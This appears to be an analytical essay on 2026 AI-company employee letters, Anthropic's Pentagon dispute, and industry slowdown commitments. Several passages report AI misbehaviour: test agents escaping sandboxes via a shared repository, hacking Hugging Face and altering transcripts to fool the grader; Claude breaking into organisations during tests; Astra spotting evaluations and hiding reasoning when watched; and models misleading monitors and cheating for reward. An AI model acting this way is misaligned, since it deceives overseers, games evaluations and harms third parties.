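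Anthropic's chief executive also had good reason to worry about losing staff. The company recruits people who care about safety, and it told the Pentagon that giving up the restrictions would "erode the very purpose" for which it was founded. Employees who had joined for that purpose could have taken well-paid jobs elsewhere. If even a few researchers with rare skills had left, Anthropic might have lost more than the $200 million agreement was worth. But the designation threatened billions of dollars, so concern about retention alone would have justified that risk only if he expected a very large number of employees to leave.

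Amodei gave up most of the usage restrictions during the talks, and Michael said that Anthropic's leaders had even proposed in December letting the military call the company to request an exception to one of its two limits. These concessions would not have satisfied employees who shared the Google petitioners' views. Either Anthropic's staff were more comfortable with military work than Google's, or Amodei did not feel bound to follow their preferences closely.

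On the day of the designation, Amodei sent his employees a memo criticising the Pentagon and OpenAI and saying that Anthropic had held its "red lines with integrity". The memo shows that he cared what they thought, but most chief executives would write to their staff after the president had denounced their company. The memo was leaked to *The Information*, a technology news site, which published it on March 4, and the government later cited it in court as a reason to distrust Anthropic.

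With its actual chief executive and staff, Anthropic had, at a rough guess, a 0.9 chance of refusing. If its employees had been indifferent to military work, the chance might have been 0.8, so they contributed about 0.1. If a typical frontier AI chief executive had been in Amodei's place, with the same employees, the chance might have been 0.4, so he contributed about 0.5. The estimate for the staff would be higher if there were evidence that researchers had threatened to resign over the earlier concessions.

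These estimates treat the workforce as a given, although Amodei and the other founders had spent five years choosing it. Executives were mostly responsible for the refusal, but they had hired people who would object to unrestricted military use, so agreeing to it would have been hard to defend to staff.

### "We Will Not Be Divided"

On February 26, the day of Amodei's statement, more than 100 Google employees wrote to Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, asking for similar limits on the military's use of the Gemini models. Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) reported the letter, citing the *New York Times*. Dean was a promising person to ask. He had expressed reservations about autonomous weapons in 2018 and already voiced support for Anthropic's position, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style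 red lines on Pentagon surveillance*.

Employees of Google and OpenAI also published a joint letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", asking the leaders of both companies to "put aside their differences" and keep refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. Staff at rival AI companies had worked together before, but on a much smaller scale. Thirteen people signed the 2024 letter calling for a right to warn.

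The signatories had a sensible strategy. Hegseth could risk punishing Anthropic because he expected other companies to replace it. If Google and OpenAI had also refused, the Pentagon would have had to accept the limits or do without most of the best models. But each company was better off making a deal if it expected the other to make one, and a promise between employees could not bind either company. The strategy also left out xAI, which made its own deal with the Pentagon.

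The number of signatures grew quickly. The Decoder reported an early count of 175 from Google and nearly 50 from OpenAI, and Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) put the total above 200 on February 27. By the next day there were 666, 573 from Google and 93 from OpenAI, according to Mr Branding's *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026). TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* later reported almost a thousand.

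The signatories were a small share of each company's workforce. Google's 573 made up about 0.3% of Alphabet's employees, far below the share that signed the Maven petition. The share was presumably higher among people who build AI models, since Alphabet also employs many salespeople, lawyers and others who don't work on Gemini. If OpenAI had about 4,500 employees at the time, its 93 signatories were about 2% of them. They would have been only 12% even if the company had not grown since November 2023. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees signed the letter for Altman's return that month, but they had a share sale to protect then and did not in 2026.

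The deadline gave the organisers little time. Hegseth's ultimatum expired on the afternoon of February 27, so most of the 666 signatures recorded the next day probably arrived after the government had acted against Anthropic. More time would have helped, but perhaps not greatly, since Google's own letter in April drew a similar number even though it asked for much more.

Every signature on the joint letter came from a confirmed current employee, which protected the letter from the accusation that outsiders had padded it. Signatories could keep their names off the public list. This made signing safer but weakened the threat, because executives could not tell how hard an anonymous signatory would be to replace.

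### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon on February 27, within hours of the government's break with Anthropic and within about a day of the signatories' letter. The signatories had asked their leaders to "continue" refusing, so they must have believed that OpenAI had not yet agreed.

The agreement reportedly included a "safety layer", an additional safeguard on the models. In his memo to staff, Amodei dismissed this as "safety theater" and accused OpenAI and the Pentagon of lying about the terms, according to Judge Lin. His judgement is somewhat less reliable because he was attacking a rival that had just replaced his company. But he had also spent three months negotiating with the same officials over the same restrictions, so he knew better than most people what they had been willing to accept.

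Two OpenAI employees, an alignment researcher and a research scientist, publicly criticised the deal, according to WrittenlyHub's *600+ Google and OpenAI Employees Just Signed a Joint Letter*. Public criticism is riskier than an anonymous signature because managers can identify the critics and their careers can suffer.

The published part of OpenAI's agreement seems to rule out certain kinds of mass domestic surveillance. That covers part of the joint letter's demands, and OpenAI's executives can reasonably cite it when employees accuse them of surrendering.

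The letter probably had little effect on the decision to sign. A contract to put AI models on classified networks takes more than a day to negotiate, and OpenAI's executives must have been discussing one before most signatories had heard of the letter. If the chance of OpenAI signing would have been 90% without any protest, the letter might have reduced it to 85%. Criticism had a better chance of affecting the wording, because executives could strengthen the protections against surveillance without giving up the contract. But OpenAI's customers were angry too, and some joined a boycott, so employees would deserve only part of the credit for any improvement.

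The Pentagon accepted some limits from OpenAI even though it had treated Anthropic severely for insisting on two. One explanation is that OpenAI's limits were weaker, as Amodei believed. Another is that officials objected more to the public argument than to the terms. Lin's findings support the second explanation, since the Pentagon had tolerated Anthropic's restrictions for two years and Michael was still trying to reach a deal with the company after the designation. Both may be true, but if the second is right, executives at other companies had reason to settle their differences with the Pentagon quietly, and an open letter from their own staff would have made that harder.

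### The employees' brief

Some employees of OpenAI and Google also supported Anthropic in court, although their companies compete with it and OpenAI had just agreed to supply the government department on the other side. They filed an amicus brief, which lets people outside a case offer the judges information or arguments. In the Washington case, they filed it on March 13, four days after Anthropic sued, and signed it in their personal capacities.

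In the California case, 38 employees of major AI companies argued that the government's actions would "chill open deliberation" among the people best placed to understand how AI could go catastrophically wrong. A researcher who saw the government threaten to cripple a company for discussing its product's risks might not speak up about future risks.

Judge Lin cited the brief in her August ruling. To prove retaliation under the First Amendment, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from continuing to speak, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. She used the employees' evidence on the second requirement, alongside a brief from trade associations.

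The government had not disputed that requirement, and Lin described the briefs as reinforcing a conclusion that Anthropic's own evidence already supported. She would almost certainly have ruled the same way without the employees. Anthropic's lawyers could assert that the harm extended beyond one company, but employees of its competitors contributed by describing that harm from experience.

In the Washington case, the docket reproduced in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs not only from the employees but also from 149 former judges, retired military officers, technology trade groups and a group of Catholic theologians. All of them supported Anthropic, but the appeals court ruled for the Pentagon.

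## The Pacing the Frontier letter, signed by executives and staff

On July 28, 2026, five months after their joint letter about the Pentagon's terms, employees of Google and OpenAI published another with employees of Anthropic, Meta and several smaller companies. This time some of their executives also signed, as did Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and they addressed the request to the US government.

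These staff and executives were on the same side, so the letter is better evidence of what each group contributes when they agree than of which group would win a dispute. It also helps show how much a letter can achieve when executives are willing to sign it.

### A request to prepare

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) says that the leading AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. If AI systems design their own successors, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement, each generation may arrive faster than the last. Suppose, for illustration, that one generation takes 12 months to build and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The next three would arrive within 10.5 months, and a regulator who needed six months to examine each model would soon fall behind.

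The signatories wrote that society "may need the option to buy time". But every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody had the tools for slowing down together. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Some news reports missed this, including Gold's CNN article *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*.

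The signatories didn't specify the tools. At a minimum, governments would need an agreed measure of progress and a way to check what each company reported. In a comment published with the letter, Jason Wolfe of OpenAI suggested that companies start by disclosing more about how they train their models and use them internally. His colleague Brandon Houghton warned that if rules covered only public models, companies might keep their most advanced systems out of public view.

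In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi Mowshowitz points to research showing that a model's internal calculations can be reproduced exactly if a company reports enough information. An inspector could presumably rerun a sample of those calculations to check whether the company had described them truthfully.

### Who signed

The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list on the first day in *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,134 signatories, 867 named and 267 anonymous. Nearly half worked at Anthropic, and only 18 came from outside the four largest groups. By the beginning of August the total was 1,324, according to Simon Willison's weblog. About 86% of them had signed by the end of the first day, so the organisers had probably collected most of the signatures privately before publishing.

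| Company | First-day signatures | Estimated share of staff | Senior signatories | Company's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 9.8% | Dario Amodei, chief executive; co-founders Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Chris Olah and Benjamin Mann | Endorsed the letter |
| OpenAI | 330 | 3.3% | Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist; Mark Chen, chief research officer | Endorsed the letter |
| Google | 191 | 1.9% (Google DeepMind) | Jasjeet Sekhon, DeepMind's chief strategy officer; Anca Dragan, head of AI safety and alignment | Did not immediately respond to CNN |
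| Meta | 62 | No estimate | Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta AI; Dawn Song, a vice-president for AI research | Declined to comment |

The percentages come from Andrew Trask, whom Mowshowitz quotes. Trask divided slightly later signature counts by LinkedIn's employee count for each company. LinkedIn's counts are unreliable because some employees have no profile and some former employees never update theirs. LinkedIn showed 10,473 employees at OpenAI, which means 3.3% had signed. If OpenAI actually had 6,000 employees, the share would be 5.8%.

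The Google figure is also flawed because Trask counted signatories from anywhere in Google, including a security chief in its cloud business, but apparently divided by the staff of DeepMind alone. If the headcount was right, DeepMind's true share was below 1.9%. Anthropic's lead is more certain than any of the individual percentages, because OpenAI could have matched Anthropic's share only if it had fewer than about 3,600 employees.

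Between the February letter about the Pentagon and the July letter, the number of signatures from OpenAI rose from 93 to 330, while the number from Google fell from 573 to 191. In February, OpenAI's staff were opposing a deal their executives wanted, but in July their chief scientist and chief research officer also signed. Google's management said nothing in support of the July letter. Executives' approval probably makes signing feel safer, but the two letters were also about different subjects, and many Google employees may have cared more about military use.

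Several people from earlier disputes signed. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team before resigning in 2024, was at Anthropic by then. Sofia Liguori and Andreas Kirsch signed as Google employees less than three months before they resigned over its military contracts. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Ilya Sutskever, who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, added their names within days, as Financial Express' *Anthropic CEO, tech leaders signal 'real AI risk'* reported.

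Signatories' job titles are an imperfect guide to who had authority. Nicholas Joseph is listed as a "Member of Technical Staff" at Anthropic, a title he shares with hundreds of ordinary engineers, but he said in a comment that he leads pretraining, the stage that produces the base models behind Claude.

The first-day list did not include Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis, Mark Zuckerberg or Elon Musk. Altman evidently did not object to the letter, since OpenAI endorsed it and he said in a podcast interview released that day that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". Two weeks earlier, Hassabis had proposed an industry-funded body under federal supervision that would test models before release.

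Zuckerberg disagreed. On the day Meta's chief scientist signed, he complained that rival labs' discourse was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Mowshowitz noted that Musk's xAI, by then part of SpaceX, was the only lab conspicuously absent.

### What the signatories wanted

Seventy of the first-day signatories left public comments, all in a personal capacity. They were only 6% of the total and probably felt more strongly than the rest, but their comments contain reasons that the short shared text does not.

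Some signatories described changes in their own work. Joseph wrote that "every month, more work is done by the models themselves", including the design of experiments. Alex Cloud, also at Anthropic, had written his own code a year earlier but now gave Claude instructions and let it run the experiments. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team there, said safety staff "have to sprint to prevent new risks to society every few months". Many were also thinking of a recent incident in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test and hacked the company Hugging Face.

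Others signed mainly so that people at different companies would know they agreed. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wrote that the letter helped establish common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows something and knows that the others know it. A researcher who is privately worried but thinks rivals aren't worried has little reason to propose a joint slowdown. Jeff Klingner, a Google engineer, thought that once people in the United States, China and the laboratories saw that the others were worried too, "that's when coordination becomes possible".

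The signers disagreed about what should happen next. David Clyde of OpenAI feared every future he could see without a negotiated slowdown soon, and his colleague Micah Carroll thought the world might need "an indefinite ban on AI development". Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the pace was dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer of Google warned that deliberately slowing AI "could do more harm than good" if done carelessly, and signed because he preferred a prepared attempt to an improvised one. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI hoped any new government powers would not be "expansive or excessive".

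Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said they wanted the ability to pause later rather than a pause now (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). It would therefore be wrong to count the 1,134 signatures as votes for slower AI.

Few of the commenters criticised their own employers directly, though Swante Scholz of Google said he worried that his company was contributing to a race that made catastrophe more likely. Most blamed competition in general, a view executives could more easily share.

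### What each group added

Executives could speak for their companies, but a senior signature did not always bring a company's endorsement. Anthropic said it supported the petition and noted that its chief executive and several co-founders had signed. OpenAI said it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Meta's chief scientist signed, but the company declined to comment. A research leader's opinion may therefore bind a company no more than an engineer's if the chief executive disagrees.

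Famous signatories also helped the letter get press attention. The Next Web wrote that "the names are the story" and listed Amodei, Pachocki and other leaders. Yet its headline, like Fortune's and CNN's, was about the workforce. A statement signed only by a dozen executives would have been easier to dismiss as lobbying, and a thousand little-known employees might have received less attention without them.

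Staff supplied nearly all the signatures, which showed that the worry extended well beyond a few leaders who give interviews. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that such agreement was striking in an industry full of bitter rivalries. The many staff signatures don't fully remove the suspicion of self-interest, though. Critics argued that established laboratories like safety rules because they keep out new competitors, and an engineer with several million dollars of stock would also profit from that.

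The two groups could also act on their request in different ways. Amodei could help arrange a slower schedule for training models, and Pachocki and Chen could argue for one from senior positions. Ordinary signatories had no such authority, but they had many of the skills needed to build the tools. Matthew Rahtz, a research engineer at Google, had worked for three years on measuring what AI systems can do. Governments would need such measurements to agree on when to slow down.

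It is unclear whether executives or staff took the lead. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the letter, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. OpenAI researchers helped with the wording, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). Researchers might have written the text first and then persuaded their executives to accept it, or they might have written only what they expected executives to accept.

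The letter probably changed company policy only a little. Anthropic had called for a global pause mechanism in June, so its support was almost certain. OpenAI was less committed. At a rough guess, it had a 70% chance of publicly backing such tools that summer without any staff signatures, and the 330 signatures might have raised that to 85%, because disowning a letter its own chief scientist had signed would have been awkward. Google and Meta did not visibly change their positions.

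### What a signature costs

The letter's sceptics thought executives had signed because they would not have to give anything up. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, wrote, "It is their company. They could just stop." Signing did not require any company to delay a model, move chips to safety research or turn away a customer. If the government ignored the request, executives could carry on as before and say they had asked for help.

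The letter's wording suited them too. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards advanced AI as an extreme danger, called the letter "softpedaling". He objected in particular to the opening sentence, in which the signatories said a dramatically better future was possible but "not guaranteed". He argued that engineers who thought their bridge might well collapse would not begin a joint statement by praising its effect on commuting. Mowshowitz agreed that the risks were worse than the letter suggested but defended the wording. He thought that a request for the power to "stop" would have lost many signatures, and that the organisers had got about as much candour as they could without losing important names.

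Sinofsky's point was fair for any executive who believed the world would be safer if one company slowed down on its own. But many signatories believed that company would only lose its position to a less careful rival. An executive could hold that view sincerely, but it is also convenient, since it excuses every company from slowing down first. Schulman offered a partial solution, urging laboratories to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. That would have taken some time and money, but the companies could have started without the government.

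Supporters can reply that a statement requiring little of its signers makes more demanding commitments easier later. Suppose three companies would each slow down only if both of the others did, and each thinks there is a 50% chance that any given rival is willing. If the rivals' decisions are independent, each company sees a 25% chance that both are willing. If a public letter raises the estimate for each rival to 70%, the chance for both rises to 49%. Nobody has promised anything, but a proposal to slow down together now looks much more likely to succeed. An executive who has signed also finds it harder to call the idea absurd a few months later.

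An earlier statement gives some reason for doubt. In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a 22-word sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) reported that Altman, Hassabis and Daniela Amodei had signed it. Altman had criticised an earlier letter calling for a pause, saying it lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". Fortune observed that the new statement was hardly more nuanced but did not call for a pause.

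The one-sentence 2023 statement on AI risk was easy for executives to sign because it committed nobody to a particular action. Later that year, OpenAI promised computing power to its Superalignment team, the kind of costly step that supporters of such statements hope for, but it dissolved the team within a year. Public agreement about the danger did not protect the people working on it when other teams wanted the chips.

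The 2026 signatories made a larger and more specific request. They asked a named government to carry out a task, so anyone can check whether it has done so. Fewer chief executives signed, though they have the most authority to act on the request. Altman and Hassabis had both signed the statement on extinction, but Amodei was the only chief executive of a leading AI company on the first-day list in 2026. The others' absence need not have meant opposition.

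Within seven weeks of the letter, Amodei, Altman and Musk were all publicly asking the industry to slow down. Nothing similar followed so quickly in 2023. That supports the idea that the letter helped bring about these appeals, but the hacking incidents and the models' rapid progress had also frightened people and might have had the same result without it.

### Washington's response

When the letter appeared, the Trump administration was already intervening in the release of AI models. Nolan reported that Anthropic had suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had delayed the full release of one of its own after officials worried about its abilities. The signatories said their proposal would build on "work already underway" to monitor releases. Mowshowitz read this as an attempt to appeal to the White House by tying the proposal to existing policy.

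It was much harder to win support for the international part. The administration had argued that international governance of AI would handicap the United States against China. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American laboratories slowed down. Most signatories would have replied that this risk was why they wanted an international effort. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, thought an agreement between the United States and China would be enough to start with.

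Altman raised pacing in his White House meetings but mainly discussed the power of OpenAI's next model family, Astra, according to Axios. In Congress, Representative Ted Lieu linked the letter to his proposed bill for an AI "kill switch".

State legislators gave the clearest answer to the letter, asking the companies themselves to act. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), published on September 3, five sponsors of AI safety laws in New York, Illinois and California called on all frontier laboratories to immediately establish a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that outside parties could verify. The legislators still wanted new laws, but did not think the laboratories should wait for them, because AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act.

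President Trump rejected a slowdown after the chief executives called for one in September. On September 13, he said that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He blamed "negative forces" for predicting things that would not happen (Duster, 2026, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*). He also said that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT" (CBS News, 2026, *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*). Congress was divided and had done little, according to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026).

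On September 29, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. The company signatories were Amodei (Anthropic), Sundar Pichai (Google), Zuckerberg (Meta), Greg Brockman (OpenAI), Jensen Huang (Nvidia) and Musk. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* reports that each company agreed to set up internal controls, have an independent auditor assess them, and form a board committee to review the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

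The accord could help the signatories of the July letter, because auditors who know how to inspect a laboratory's models might later help to verify a slowdown. But some companies were already taking some of the accord's steps, and none of the steps described limits how fast a company may develop AI. Executives negotiated the accord with the president, and their boards will supervise compliance, so employees have no formal part in it. Amodei said afterwards that the way to address the risks was "still under discussion".

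Trump continued to oppose international rules, telling Asian and Pacific leaders at a summit in Shenzhen on November 19 that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US opposes globalist regulation of AI* (2026). The next day, he said that he and China's president, Xi Jinping, had agreed to "some joint guardrails", Los Angeles Times' *Trump says he'll penalize U.S. companies that build data centers* (2026) reported. This is the closest he has come to the international effort the signatories wanted, but he gave no details.

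On December 3, administration officials met representatives of the six companies and set deadlines for the accord. The companies agreed to form internal safety-monitoring teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that they also aim to hold the first board committee reviews by that date. The controls are supposed to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, as OpenAI's did in July. None of the announced deadlines concerns the pace of development.

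## A resignation at Anthropic and the slowdown commitments that followed

On September 8, 2026, six weeks after the *Pacing the Frontier* letter appeared, one of its signatories, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Four days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that the industry had to slow down. Something similar seemed to happen in November, when Axios reported that employees of Anthropic and OpenAI thought some models were too unsafe to release. Within a week, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model.

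The dates cast doubt on the impression that staff twice forced a chief executive to act. Anthropic had told investors about the training delay a month before the Axios report, and OpenAI's chief scientist was calling for slowdowns before Coxon resigned.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses that its models escaped a test and attacked the company Hugging Face |
| July 30 | Anthropic discloses that Claude broke into three organisations' systems during tests |
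| By September 6 | OpenAI's chief scientist says he hopes for voluntary slowdowns |
| September 8 | Coxon resigns from Anthropic |
| September 12 | Amodei calls for a slower pace and commits Anthropic to embedded evaluators |
| September 28 | OpenAI halts the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra |
| October 15 | Anthropic announces that six outside evaluators have employee-level access |
| October 26 | Anthropic tells investors that it has delayed training a new model |
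| November 19 | Anthropic's shares begin trading |
| November 24 | Axios reports staff fears about unreleased models |
| November 30 | Amodei announces the training delay, a pause in general releases and a 14-day wait |

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing an unreleased model on ExploitGym, an internal benchmark of how well models exploit flaws in software. The AI agents worked in sandboxes, which are meant to keep a test away from real computers. But the sandboxes shared a software repository, and the agents used it to communicate, according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*. Together they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, where they believed they would find some of the answers. Then they altered the transcripts of their activity to trick the automated grader.

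Hugging Face had noticed the intrusion about a week before OpenAI's announcement. The agents had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Mowshowitz wrote in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI had trained models for months with access to what was in effect a shared message board, and discovered this only after the attack.

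Other companies soon disclosed incidents too. Anthropic's staff reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. Meta reported a similar incident on August 5 and Google did so in September, by which time it was hard to attribute the problem to one company's carelessness.

In *Pacing consensus*, a blog post dated September 6, Sloan (2026) quoted OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Pachocki expected and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become commonplace until companies had agreed on shared safety standards.

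### Coxon's resignation

Coxon was 27 and had worked on pretraining for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, which he joined earlier in 2026. Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* reports that he moved to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety, switched to safety research a week before he resigned, and left two months before his equity was due to vest. Anthropic's shares began trading ten weeks later, so leaving probably cost him a lot of money.

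He announced it in seven posts on X. According to Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'*, he wrote that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone within the decade, and that many executives and senior researchers admitted more fear in private than to the press. He thought many OpenAI employees had not grasped what was at stake. He said Anthropic's employees had, but the company felt compelled to race in case somebody less careful got there first.

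Coxon was fairly hopeful about agreements between American companies, and thought the attack on Hugging Face had made such agreements more likely. He was less hopeful about preventing a global race, which he said might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities.

Two days later, Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) put the audience for his posts at 100 million people. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) put it at 169 million by September 13, 28 times the audience for Jan Leike's 2024 resignation from OpenAI.

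Several colleagues still at Anthropic backed Coxon. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment research, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan. Hubinger put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at more than 10% without stronger regulation or a coordinated slowdown. Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, put it at 70% under the same condition.

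Those replies probably mattered as much as the resignation. Current employees took up the criticism within hours, and one of them ran the relevant research. After that, Anthropic could not easily describe Coxon as a disgruntled junior employee, and Amodei did not try to. According to paddo, he said, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him."

### What Amodei promised in September

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models' capabilities. He was explicit that this did not mean halting training. He wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and outsiders to confirm that they had done so. His plan had three steps:

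1. Embedded evaluators: each frontier company gives a team of outside assessors continuing access much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
2. Democratic coordination: companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Global coordination: democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

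Anthropic committed only to embedded evaluators. Amodei wrote that the evaluators would have desks, badges and company computers, and could publish their conclusions without editorial control by Anthropic, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). The company could remove sensitive information, but not a finding that merely made it look bad.

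Competitors who agree to limit their own progress risk breaking antitrust law, so Amodei asked the US government for a waiver that would let AI companies coordinate. He also set out four levels of ambition for negotiations with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause, as The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* explains.

The commitment did not require Anthropic to delay training any model. Infobae made this criticism on the day the essay appeared, noting that Anthropic had agreed to let others monitor it, but that any actual slowdown depended on someone else. The criticism is accurate, though evaluators would be useful for a later slowdown, because a company is unlikely to hold back a model in return for a rival's promise to do the same unless somebody can check that the rival has kept its word.

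Altman endorsed the essay and said OpenAI would adopt embedded evaluators too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Musk also supported Amodei, but thought research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Demis Hassabis added his support within two days.

### What the companies delivered

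Anthropic began to keep its promise about evaluators within five weeks. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported on October 15 that six employees of METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI models, had Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessors. They could not see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture.

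Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may publicly object to those redactions without revealing what they cover. The company's other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that reviews part of Anthropic's risk reports, needs the company's approval to publish.

These terms took some bargaining. Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets. That was hard to reconcile with Anthropic's promise of no editorial control. A person familiar with the talks said the company had recently become more open. At this stage, METR's negotiators, and perhaps the prospect of an embarrassing news story, seem to have done more than Anthropic's staff to hold the company to that promise.

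Amodei had compared evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. The comparison overstates their independence, because a bank does not choose its supervisor. The American Conservative also noted that METR gets some of its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but Anthropic pays another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, $1 billion over five years.

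METR has nevertheless published at least one finding unflattering to its host, Anthropic. After reviewing internal data and interviewing staff, it estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with help from AI, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The report appeared weeks after Amodei said the industry must slow down.

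OpenAI's record is harder to assess. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz credited the labs with letting evaluators in but thought they had not provided the full employee-like access they had promised. He attributed this mainly to the trouble and expense of protecting intellectual property.

OpenAI did slow down briefly in other ways. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) describes how the company paused its biggest training run for a few weeks after finding that its Astra model was extremely good at hacking. Safety testers then found that Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI they could not determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

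On September 28, however, OpenAI halted the rollout of a later version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its own researchers had raised safety concerns, KTVU reported. The researchers influenced executives by reporting problems that it was their job to look for, which is a quieter kind of staff influence than a viral resignation.

### The November announcements

On November 24, Axios published Mills's (2026) *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, which drew on more than two dozen sources. They described internal models much more capable than anything the companies had released. Some of these models had written misleading explanations of their reasoning to satisfy human monitors, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for passing tests, was also teaching models to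 cheat for the reward.

Staff disagreed about what to do. Some thought the problem was fixable, others wanted to keep future models for internal use, and some wanted the companies to stop training new ones. Several said their executives had grown out of touch with the danger, according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They’ve Built Something So Dangerous They Can’t Control* (2026). The debate was evidently serious, but two dozen sources are too few to show how common each view was at companies with thousands of employees. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal did not make it safe, and that it might hold back even at a cost.

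Six days later, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed five principles for federal legislation and described steps Anthropic had taken on its own. It had moved the start of pretraining for its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment. It had paused the general release of new frontier models until it got better at detecting misuse. As an experiment, after training any model that advanced the frontier, it would also wait 14 days before using that model for research into making later models more capable. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) adds that safety work is exempt from the wait, and that Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days.

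Most of the headlines were about the training delay, which will probably have the least effect of the commitments. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, though he thought the model slightly understated the effect. Anthropic's other research continues during the six weeks without pretraining, so the company loses much less than six weeks of progress.

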